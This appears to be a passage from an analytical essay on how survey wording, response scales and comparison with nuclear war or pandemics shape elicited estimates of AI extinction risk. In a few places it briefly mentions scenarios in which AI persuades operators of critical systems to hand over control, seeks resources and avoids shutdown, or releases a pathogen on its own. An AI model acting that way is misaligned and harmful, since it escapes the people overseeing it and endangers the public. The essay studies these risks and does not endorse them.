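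The two groups nearly agreed when asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, which included AI killing half of humanity. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. The skeptics still thought AI would not go badly soon, but they thought it could well do so later. An answer of 0.1% for this century is therefore poor evidence that someone considers AI safe.

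### High on AI, high on everything

Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. This suggests that their views about AI did not depend only on facts about AI.

Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. Someone who doubts that governments can respond well to new dangers has a reason to worry about all of them. People may also use the probability scale differently. Suppose two forecasters have the same vague impression that AI is a small risk and nuclear war a smaller one. If one writes 1% and 0.2% and the other writes 0.01% and 0.002%, they will appear to disagree by a factor of 100 about both hazards, although they may not disagree about anything they could put into words.

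The hazards also overlap. An AI system could help someone build a pathogen or make nuclear war more likely, so a person who expects dangerous AI could reasonably raise all three estimates.

Experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave almost identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. This doesn't fit the idea that the experts were simply more pessimistic about every danger. Karger thinks the two groups agreed because there are useful records of how often asteroids have hit the Earth. When people can start from the same base rate, their temperament and their habits with numbers may matter less.

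Experts were gloomier than superforecasters on most of the general questions that Williams describes, such as when humanity will go extinct and how happy Americans will be in 2100. But they were more hopeful about democracy, expecting 55% of the world's population to live under autocracy in 2100, while superforecasters expected 65.5%. They also gave a 12.5% chance of a self-sustaining space colony by then, compared with 3% from superforecasters. The two groups roughly agreed on the chance that world crop production will collapse.

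Perhaps the experts expected more change of every kind than the superforecasters did. AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy that quickly has more reason both to fear it and to expect a colony on Mars.

Who took part could also have affected the results. According to figures from the full report, quoted by readers of the institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But selection could also have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Karger recalls three superforecasters who declined to join because they thought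 the experts were wrong, and suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

### Asking researchers about AI alone

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its questions concern AI and don't ask for estimates of other catastrophes. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Different researchers saw different versions of the question about extinction:

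| What researchers gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |

The last result is odd because the median for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. The narrower event can't be more likely, since the broader one also covers other routes, such as people who might use AI to kill everyone deliberately. The 2022 survey had found the same two medians.

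Support theory could explain the difference, because "future AI advances" may bring few scenarios to mind, while "human inability to control" AI describes one. But the true effect may be smaller than it looks. People favor round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. If 51 people in 100 answer 5% and the rest answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two of those 51 switch to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

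Wording also changed researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and others for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The median answer from the first group was that the chance would reach 50% in 40 years, while the second group put the chance within 40 years at 30%.

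Earlier questions in a survey may affect forecasts even more. In 2016, some researchers forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 45 years. Others first considered when machines would take over particular jobs, such as truck driving and surgery, and then forecast when all jobs would be automated. Their forecast reached 50% in 122 years. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 77-year gap is hard to justify. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded people of obstacles, although the change from "tasks" to "jobs" could also have contributed.

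The AI experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction by 2100, and the researchers in 2023 gave 5% for the next 100 years. This difference may have causes other than the tournament's comparison of AI with other hazards. The 2023 question also counted permanent disempowerment, which should raise the answer. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, while the researchers answered almost a year after it. The tournament's experts had also debated the subject for months, whereas the researchers answered a questionnaire. Before that debate, the experts' median was 6%, higher than the researchers' 5%.

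Assumptions about AI progress can also change the estimates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among the AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. Quoting the 6% without its assumption would make the AI experts seem three times as worried as they were.

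Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that people might not be able to control. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek resources and avoid being shut down.

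So some AI experts may be unfamiliar with the hazard they are judging, even though they know a lot about AI. Learning the arguments might not make them worry, though. People who already find AI frightening are more likely to read about AI safety, and the skeptics who spent 50 to 100 hours in the institute's later project stayed skeptical.

### Newer panels on nuclear war and pandemics

The institute has since asked experts about other hazards one at a time. For *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as more than 10 million deaths, by 2045. The median was 5% for the specialists and 1% for the superforecasters.

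In the tournament, superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. Any nuclear war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so the superforecasters who considered nuclear war by itself should have given the higher number, unless they expected most of the danger to fall between 2045 and 2050.

Considering nuclear war alongside other ways civilization could end might have raised the superforecasters' estimate in the tournament. But the two groups of superforecasters weren't identical, and the tournament began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when many of its teams were discussing whether Russia would use nuclear weapons. The specialists' median estimate was 5% for the smaller disaster when they judged nuclear war alone and 3.4% for the larger one in the tournament, so their medians don't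 show the same contradiction.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* shows why AI risks can be hard to separate from older hazards. In the study, 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of skill, such as matching a team of experts at solving problems in a virology lab.

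On these figures, AI would account for four fifths of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic. When a survey lists "AI" and "a pandemic" as separate causes, it is unclear where to count an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice. If people count it only as a pandemic, progress in AI could raise their estimates of pandemic risk but not of AI risk. If they count it under both, adding up the hazards will count the same deaths twice. Williams raises a similar problem with the tournament, where it was unclear whether any of the bioweapons questions covered an AI system that released a pathogen on its own.

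### Whether experts resist context effects

People who work on AI risk often assume that the order of questions, the list of hazards and the response scale affect experts' answers less than the public's. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected the response scale to have less effect on experts, because they have settled views, and on superforecasters, because they have practice with probabilities. The tournament partly supports the assumption, since months of argument barely changed most participants' views.

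An expert who stands firm in an argument may still give different answers to differently worded questions. Someone could be certain that AI is dangerous, reject every objection, and still have no reason to write 3% instead of 0.3%. The AI researchers' forecasts in 2016 changed with the wording. So did those of the leading decision analysts whom Fox and Clemen studied, whose job is to help other people estimate probabilities.

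The superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of extinction from natural and engineered pathogens each fell about tenfold between the survey before the tournament and the one after it. That drop is larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI. The superforecasters hadn't debated those questions, though they had discussed smaller pandemics and other ways that humanity might die out. They may have learned something about pathogens, or become more comfortable with very small numbers after months of using them. Some of the change could also be due to dropouts, since 89 superforecasters answered the first survey and 73 the second.

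The assumption is hard to test on specialists partly because there are so few of them. If the institute had split its 30 or so AI experts into one group that judged AI alone and another that judged it beside nuclear war, each group would have had about 15 people. Their estimates differed by orders of magnitude, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem because thousands of people answer them. AI Impacts already gives different researchers different wordings, so it could add a version that asks about nuclear war and pandemics first.

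## What makes an elicited estimate defensible

Nobody can check an estimate of human extinction against the outcome, but people who want to use one can ask whether it passes four tests:

- Coherence: the person's probabilities agree with one another under the rules of probability.
- Stability: people give much the same answer when a pollster asks the same question in equivalent formats, such as percentages and odds.
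- Calibration: on questions that have since resolved (their answers are now known), events to which the same people gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time.
- Stated reasons: the forecaster explains the number in enough detail for a critic to point to the step they reject.

An estimate that passes all four could still be wrong. No published estimate of extinction from AI clearly passes them all, but some ways of asking produce estimates that come closer than others.

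### Coherence

In 2023, a sample of Americans gave AI a median 15% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Suppose that is right, and that four other hazards are each at least as likely to cause it. If the five hazards are independent, the chance of surviving them all is at most 0.85⁵, or about 44%, so the total chance of extinction is at least 56%. Yet the college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of extinction from all causes at 5%.

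The 56% depends on generous assumptions. People who pick nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction have said only that one hazard is likelier than AI, and two hazards at 15% or more give a total of at least 28%. The hazards also may not be independent, since AI could help start a nuclear war. But the estimates conflict even without these assumptions, because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. If AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction, the total can't be 5%.

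Still, no respondent has contradicted themselves, because different people gave the two numbers. Everyone in the 2023 sample might put the total for all causes at 60%, and the graduates' own median for AI was 2%. If one group had given both medians, someone in it would have to have contradicted themselves, because when each person's estimate for AI is no higher than their estimate for all causes, the group's median for AI can't be higher than its median for all causes.

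In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI researchers gave a median 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control, but a median 5% chance of the same outcomes from AI by any route. These medians conflict within one population, because the second estimate should include the first.

Coherence is a weak test because very different estimates can pass it. The graduates' medians passed in both formats, with 2% for AI and 5% for all causes in the first, and 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million in the second. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives two more coherent sets of estimates. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Toby Ord's total for existential catastrophe is about 17%, with 10 points from AI. AI makes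 up about 60% of the total in both, but Ord's numbers are more than three times as high.

To test whether a person's estimates are consistent, a pollster has to ask that person about AI, each other hazard and extinction from any cause. The pollster can also ask about different dates, because extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. In their 2022 plan for forecasting existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend such checks especially for events with probabilities close to zero, where even careful people can give erratic estimates and there are no outcomes to correct them.

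### Stability, and why averaging formats is no cure

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal test of stability that covered only AI. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, either by typing a number, moving a slider or choosing from buttons that showed ranges. The overall median was 11% and the mean 24%, but people who used the buttons gave substantially lower answers. One button covered chances below 1% and another 1% to 5%, which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. AI Impacts doesn't say whether it assigned the formats at random, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

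The same people then read an argument that AI is dangerous and gave a second estimate. In the main round, 65% repeated their first answer, 20% went up and 15% went down. As a control, some read an argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production, which readers rated the third most compelling of the eleven. Some of the movement was therefore probably noise, particularly among people using a slider, who would have struggled to select the same number twice. A pollster who finds that context moves estimates by a point or two should first measure how much they move when nothing relevant has changed.

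How much an estimate can vary and still be useful depends on the decision. Suppose a government could halve the chance of extinction from AI for $10 billion, and it values each life saved at $1 million. With 8 billion people alive, the program is worth the money if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 400,000. An estimate that varies between 2% and 15% is stable enough for this decision. The graduates' estimates were not, because 2% is far above the threshold and 1 in 30 million is far below it.

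An average of the two estimates would be hard to defend. The geometric mean of 2% and 1 in 30 million, their midpoint on a scale of orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 39,000. Neither way of asking produced this number, and quite possibly no respondent believed it. Using it would also settle the government's decision in favor of the program, when the evidence is that people say yes in one format and no in the other.

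The average also depends on which formats the pollster includes. If a slider had given a median of 1%, the geometric mean of all three would be about 1 in 5,300, seven times that of the original two. Their ordinary average is about 1%, because the smaller number adds almost nothing.

Averaging improves accuracy when errors are partly random. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts on questions that have resolved. But a format can bias most people in the same direction, and adding respondents won't remove that bias. Averaging the estimates from two biased formats gives the right answer only if the biases cancel, and nobody knows whether they do here.

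### The tournament's short-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that superforecasters and experts had assigned to four results in AI that came true:

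| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. It's less clear how much this should count against the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' numbers as on the superforecasters' (the product of one column divided by the product of the other). But a single mistake, expecting language models to improve more slowly than they did, could explain all four. In that case the results are closer to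 one piece of evidence, and the ratio is more like 2.5.

The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. This fits the idea that the experts expected more change of every kind, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Neither group's typical member was more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

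The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't help in choosing between high and low estimates.

Another reason the AI questions bear only weakly on extinction is that they concern how fast AI improves, while an estimate of extinction also depends on what happens once AI is very capable. When the institute asked superforecasters to assume that AI able to replace human labor would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction rose only to 1%. A superforecaster who accepted that AI was moving faster than expected could therefore still disagree with the experts about the danger.

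Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to very small probabilities. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the tournaments that first identified superforecasters asked about outcomes with roughly a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They concede that sound statistical reasons exist to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had tested how rare events must be for this to happen.

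Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI forecasting, think such a test is hopeless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never answers below 1%. The two judge different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

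These figures depend heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and all the true probabilities were below 1%, roughly 1,100 questions would be enough under the first rule, which is a large but feasible test. Smaller probabilities require more questions. Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in a million would take about 11 million. So a tournament could show who exaggerates risks of 1 in 1,000, but it probably couldn't show whether someone who puts extinction at 1 in 30 million should have put it at 1 in 3 million.

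### Reasons and reference classes

If calibration can't show whether an estimate is defensible, much depends on the reasons behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. Insurers use a reference class, a set of similar past events, such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Physicists can sometimes deduce a probability from a model they trust. A forecaster with neither has to offer a subjective judgment and ask the skeptic to trust it.

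They find that reference classes, theory and subjective judgment all fall short for AI. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is no accepted theory for calculating the answer. Subjective judgments vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or lower, and another quarter put it at 12% or higher.

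Narayanan and Kapoor were also unimpressed by the forecasters' written explanations, in which some imagined AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They don't object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

They conclude that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine, and that "forecasters say 3%" is not such a justification.

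Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report the argument, made in defence of forecasting, that every event is unique in some way and that whether it looks unique depends on how one defines the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but think AI extinction is much closer to unique than the wars and elections on which forecasters have proved themselves. That seems right, since even a country leaving the eurozone, which would also be unprecedented, has close parallels: countries have left other agreements and changed currencies many times.

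The stronger reply is that policy can't do without probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues make this argument against Nassim Taleb and others who want society to guard against systemic disasters without estimating their chances. Planning for disasters soon becomes expensive, so governments have to set priorities based partly on how likely each disaster seems. Someone who refuses to estimate must either respond to every frightening story or make the estimate without admitting it.

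This shows that a government needs a judgment about likelihood, but it doesn't make the available estimates reliable. Governments often don't need a precise estimate. In the $10 billion example, officials need only decide whether the chance is above 1 in 400,000. They could defend a judgment that it is by arguing that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people, that nobody knows how to guarantee control of them, and that it would take great confidence to put the risk below 1 in 400,000. A critic can dispute each of those claims, but it is much harder to argue about whether the risk is 3% or 1%.

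Zach Freitas-Groff has tried to build the missing reference classes. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, asks how often something comparable to superhuman AI has caused extinction or serious failure, and uses the frequency as a starting point for the risk by 2070. The weighted averages vary a great deal:

| Reference class | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that go extinct | 6.7% |
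| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that the next one causes extinction | 3.9% |
| Cars, drugs and other products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other proposed extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The starting point ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Even within a single class, new species, the figure falls from 6.7% to 0.5% if one uses a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one.

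The row on inventions shows where such numbers come from. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff gets a positive number by starting from a standard statistical assumption about the unknown rate and updating it on the record. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

The chance is 5% with 9 past inventions and 0.5% with 99, so it depends on how many inventions count as threatening, which is a matter of opinion. It also depends on the starting assumption. If every possible rate had seemed equally likely at the outset, the chance after 99 inventions would be about 1%.

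Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and lists reasons to doubt each class. Critics call the method "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. But the exercise is more useful to a debate than another survey would be, because it shows what someone must believe to reach a high or low number. Anyone who starts near 7% thinks AI will be to us roughly as humans have been to other species, and a skeptic can argue that the comparison fails.

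### Whether familiar hazards escape the objection

The last row of the table uses familiar hazards as the evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff reasons that when people have only intuitive arguments that something could end humanity, it makes sense to look at the other things people have said could do so. That class includes asteroids, supernovas and biological attacks, and it gives the lowest starting point in the table. One reason to distrust this starting point is that AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue a goal and adapt when people try to stop it.

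A more basic problem is that most familiar hazards have no record of human extinction either. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Because the system is purely physical, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

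Nuclear war also lacks a reference class. Researchers can study past crises and false alarms, and can model smoke and crop failure. But whether a war starts, how far it escalates and whether the last survivors recover depend on human decisions that nobody can model in this way. Estimates of deaths from biological attacks often extrapolate far past the largest attack on record. Rejecting the experts' 3% estimate for AI because it lacks a reference class would also mean rejecting their 0.55% estimate for nuclear weapons.

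For smaller disasters, the objection applies more strongly to AI than to pandemics. Pandemics have killed millions of people several times, so an estimate of the chance of one that kills ten million has a reference class that an equivalent estimate for AI lacks. Comparing AI with familiar hazards therefore better supports claims about which hazards we can estimate than claims about which is most likely to end humanity.

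### How seven designs compare

Researchers can't calibrate any elicitation design on extinction, but they can test some designs on questions whose answers become known.

| Design | Can researchers check coherence? | What makes answers unstable? | Usable on questions that resolve? | Are reasons recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question about AI | No | Response format | Yes | Only if asked |
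| Panel of several hazards | Yes, with a question on all causes | Choice and grouping of hazards | Yes | Only if asked |
| Forced choice | Barely | Length and content of the list | Partly | No |
| Free recall | No | Recent news, sorting of answers | No | Rarely |
| Ladder of reference events | Yes, if it covers several hazards | Choice of events | Yes | No |
| Conditional steps | Yes | Number and wording of steps | Yes, for early steps | Yes |
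| Predicting other groups' answers | Yes, if the questions overlap | Published estimates | Yes | If teams must explain |

A single question about AI is cheap and easy to repeat, so it is useful for tracking change, but it gives a pollster nothing to compare the answer with. The question may also suggest an idea to respondents. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that asking directly about extinction from AI promotes the idea.

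A panel of hazards does better on coherence, provided it also asks about extinction from any cause. But hazards don't always fit on one scale, even within one subject. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. After a pilot, the researchers raised the threshold for a "catastrophic" financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage a year. "Severe" still ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither category. The researchers advise care in comparing risks directly. They also chose not to split the risks further, because the experts already had too much to rate. A panel with AI, nuclear war and pandemics would face the same trade-off between detail and workload.

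Forced choice and free recall don't produce probabilities, so they can't support a claim about how likely extinction is. They are better evidence about what people have in mind. But when the number of answers is limited, people may name one hazard and leave out another, so two hazards can seem to compete even if the same people worry about both. Rethink Priorities compared its free-recall results with 1,000 random reshufflings to separate real associations from this effect, and found few worth reporting.

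A ladder of reference events helps people express small probabilities, but it fails the stability test if their estimates depend on the rarest event listed. Researchers can check this by giving one group a ladder that ends at 1 in 300,000 and another group one that ends at 1 in 10 million. If the median estimate for AI moves with the rarest event, people are taking their view from the ladder; otherwise, they are using it to express a view they already hold.

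Of these designs, breaking extinction into conditional steps is the best at getting people to state their reasons. A person might estimate the chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans, then the chance that such an AI pursues its own aims, and so on. Two people whose final estimates are 0.1% and 10% can then find the step on which they differ. Early steps may also resolve within a few years, so the tournament's AI questions could count as evidence on the first step, though they count for little on the last.

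But multiplication magnifies small errors. Suppose each of six steps has a true chance of 80%, given the ones before it. The product is 26%. If someone states 64% for every step, a fifth too low, the product drops to 7%. People may well make this mistake if they forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A single chain also makes the total too low because it leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

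The method is also easy to abuse. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four probabilities and shows values that reproduce well-known estimates. With 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, for example, its model gives 0.38%, the superforecasters' median. These values are reasonable as illustrations, and the paper notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has yet asked experts for the four numbers. But anyone could pick probabilities to match a total they already believed, so the probabilities are evidence only if people estimate them before seeing the result.

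Karger and colleagues propose an "evidence ratio" for comparing events that might precede a catastrophe. Forecasters estimate the chance of catastrophe if an event happens and again if it doesn't. The ratio is the difference between the two average estimates, divided by the average of their standard deviations, which measure how much the forecasters disagree. If the average estimate is 10% when AI passes a demanding test and 2% when it fails, and the standard deviations are 4 and 2 percentage points, the ratio is 8 divided by 3, or about 2.7. It should be close to zero for an irrelevant event, such as the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series. A high ratio means that the outcome would change forecasters' estimates and bring them closer together, so the event is worth watching.

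### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for distant dates, gives forecasters feedback in days instead of decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wanted to pair every long-term forecast with a prediction of another team's median answer.

Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero without any effort, search online briefly and write 100 million, or build careful models and write 500 million. None of them gains by changing their answer alone, so any of these outcomes could be stable. The careful answer is the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one forecaster will always work carefully, and if they expect careful work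 to lead everyone to the same answer.

In their experiment, 1,284 people made predictions about COVID-19, the weather, oil prices and similar subjects three to four weeks ahead, and reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewards for accuracy. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which used each person's full range of predictions.

On all of these questions, effort brings people closer to the truth, and therefore closer to one another. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction, where more research may not change anyone's mind. They also point out that the tournament's medians are now public. A forecaster in the next tournament could do well by copying them, and the organizers might mistake the copied forecasts for independent confirmation.

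Agreement can add little support to an estimate, as answers from AI systems show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same question the AI researchers had answered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. For 1,321 human researchers, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' answers would therefore predict one another very well. But Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts, so their 241 answers may add little information to those polls. The models were also all given a single English prompt, so their agreement hasn't passed the stability test either.

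How forecasts are scored also matters when probabilities are tiny. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 1 in a million, and it happens. Their scores on the widely used Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, are 1.96 and 2.00. Their logarithmic scores, the natural logarithms of the probabilities they gave, are −4.6 and −13.8. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score for existential risks because it separates such forecasts clearly. Under this rule, a forecast of zero for an event that happens scores negative infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

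This penalty favors answers that look high, and with good reason, though Narayanan and Kapoor think it encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. If someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 1 in a million, the answer with the best expected score is the average, about 0.5%, which is also the probability they should act on.

### An experiment that would isolate comparison

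The tests above can show that an estimate is shaky, but not whether comparison with other hazards is the cause. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to judge AI alone or beside nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and keep everything else the same. Searches up to December 2026 found no published experiment that did this.

The nearest thing is a survey of 2,000 Americans by GovAI, a research center on AI policy. According to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, each person rated five global risks drawn at random from a list of 15. The risks appeared one at a time, and people said how likely each was to happen within 10 years and how bad it would be:

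| Risk | More likely than not (60% or higher) | Impact would be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful consequences of AI | 28% | 15% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 33% | 38% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 35% | 20% |
| Failure to address climate change | 45% | 14% |

The 573 people who rated AI had all read that they would consider five global risks, so nobody judged AI in complete isolation. The AI item also covered any widespread harm, including harm to the economy, which is far broader than extinction. But the risks were drawn at random, and if their order was random too, about 115 people rated AI before seeing any other risk, and the rest rated it after at least one. A researcher with the raw data could compare the two groups. This would be a weak version of the missing experiment, but it would not require new data.

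An experiment on other hazards suggests how survey instructions might affect ratings of AI risks. *Survey instructions bias perceptions of environmental health risks* (2024) randomly assigned 800 people to read instructions that highlighted electromagnetic fields, carbon monoxide or no particular hazard. Everyone then rated the same series of hazards. Highlighting electromagnetic fields, the less familiar of the two, raised their perceived risk but didn't change the ratings of the other hazards.

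If AI works the same way, a survey introduced as being about AI will get higher ratings of AI risk than one introduced as being about global risks in general. The cause would be the attention the survey draws to AI rather than a contrast with nuclear war. However, everyone in this experiment rated several hazards, so it tested the effect of a survey's introduction, not the effect of rating each hazard separately.

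A direct test would vary three things independently:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Context | AI alone, or AI with nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change |
| Response scale | A percentage with decimals allowed, or "1 in X" |
| Reference events | None, or ten everyday events spread evenly from common to rare |

This makes eight groups. All of them would read the same definition of extinction and the same deadline, such as 2100. Groups judging several hazards would see them in random order. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up changed the scale and added reference events at the same time, and this design would separate their effects. It would also show whether context matters more on one scale than on the other. Another group that judged only nuclear war could show whether estimates of that risk also change with context.

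Researchers should analyze the answers in log odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and taking the logarithm to base 10 turns factors of ten into equal steps. Otherwise a change from 40% to 50% would count for far more than a change from 1% to 1 in a million. Answers of 0% or 100% have no log odds, so researchers need a rule for handling them before they see the data. An estimated 13% of Americans would have answered zero in 2023. Researchers could, for example, ask everyone who answers zero whether they mean the event is impossible or just too unlikely to bother with.

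The experiment doesn't have to be huge. With a standard deviation of σ and a shift of δ, both in orders of magnitude, the number of people needed in each of two groups is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. If σ is 1.5 and δ is 0.5, each group needs about 141 people. A shift of 0.5 would lower an estimate from 15% to about 5%.

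The spread of 1.5 is an assumption, but a reasonable one for percentages. The quartiles of the tournament's AI experts, 0.25% and 12%, imply a spread of about 1.3 if their log odds follow a bell curve. Answers in the form "1 in X" could vary much more, and with a spread of 2.5, each group would need about 390 people.

With a spread of 1.5, the experiment would need 141 people in each of the eight groups, or about 1,130 in total, roughly the size of an ordinary opinion poll. Half would judge AI alone, so the experiment could detect an overall effect of context as small as a quarter of an order of magnitude. It could also detect a difference of half an order of magnitude between the effects of context on the two scales.

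### What to publish with an estimate

Until someone runs such an experiment, anyone who publishes an estimate of AI risk should give the answers from separate and joint evaluation, the range across response formats, and the exact wording of each question. If they asked in only one way, they should say so next to the number.

The Forecasting Research Institute could then report its result for the public this way: "College graduates estimated several extinction risks. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million when they completed '1 in X' after reading the odds of everyday events. We did not ask anyone about AI alone." This is too long for a headline, but a reader who saw only the 2% would not know that the same population also gave a median of 1 in 30 million.
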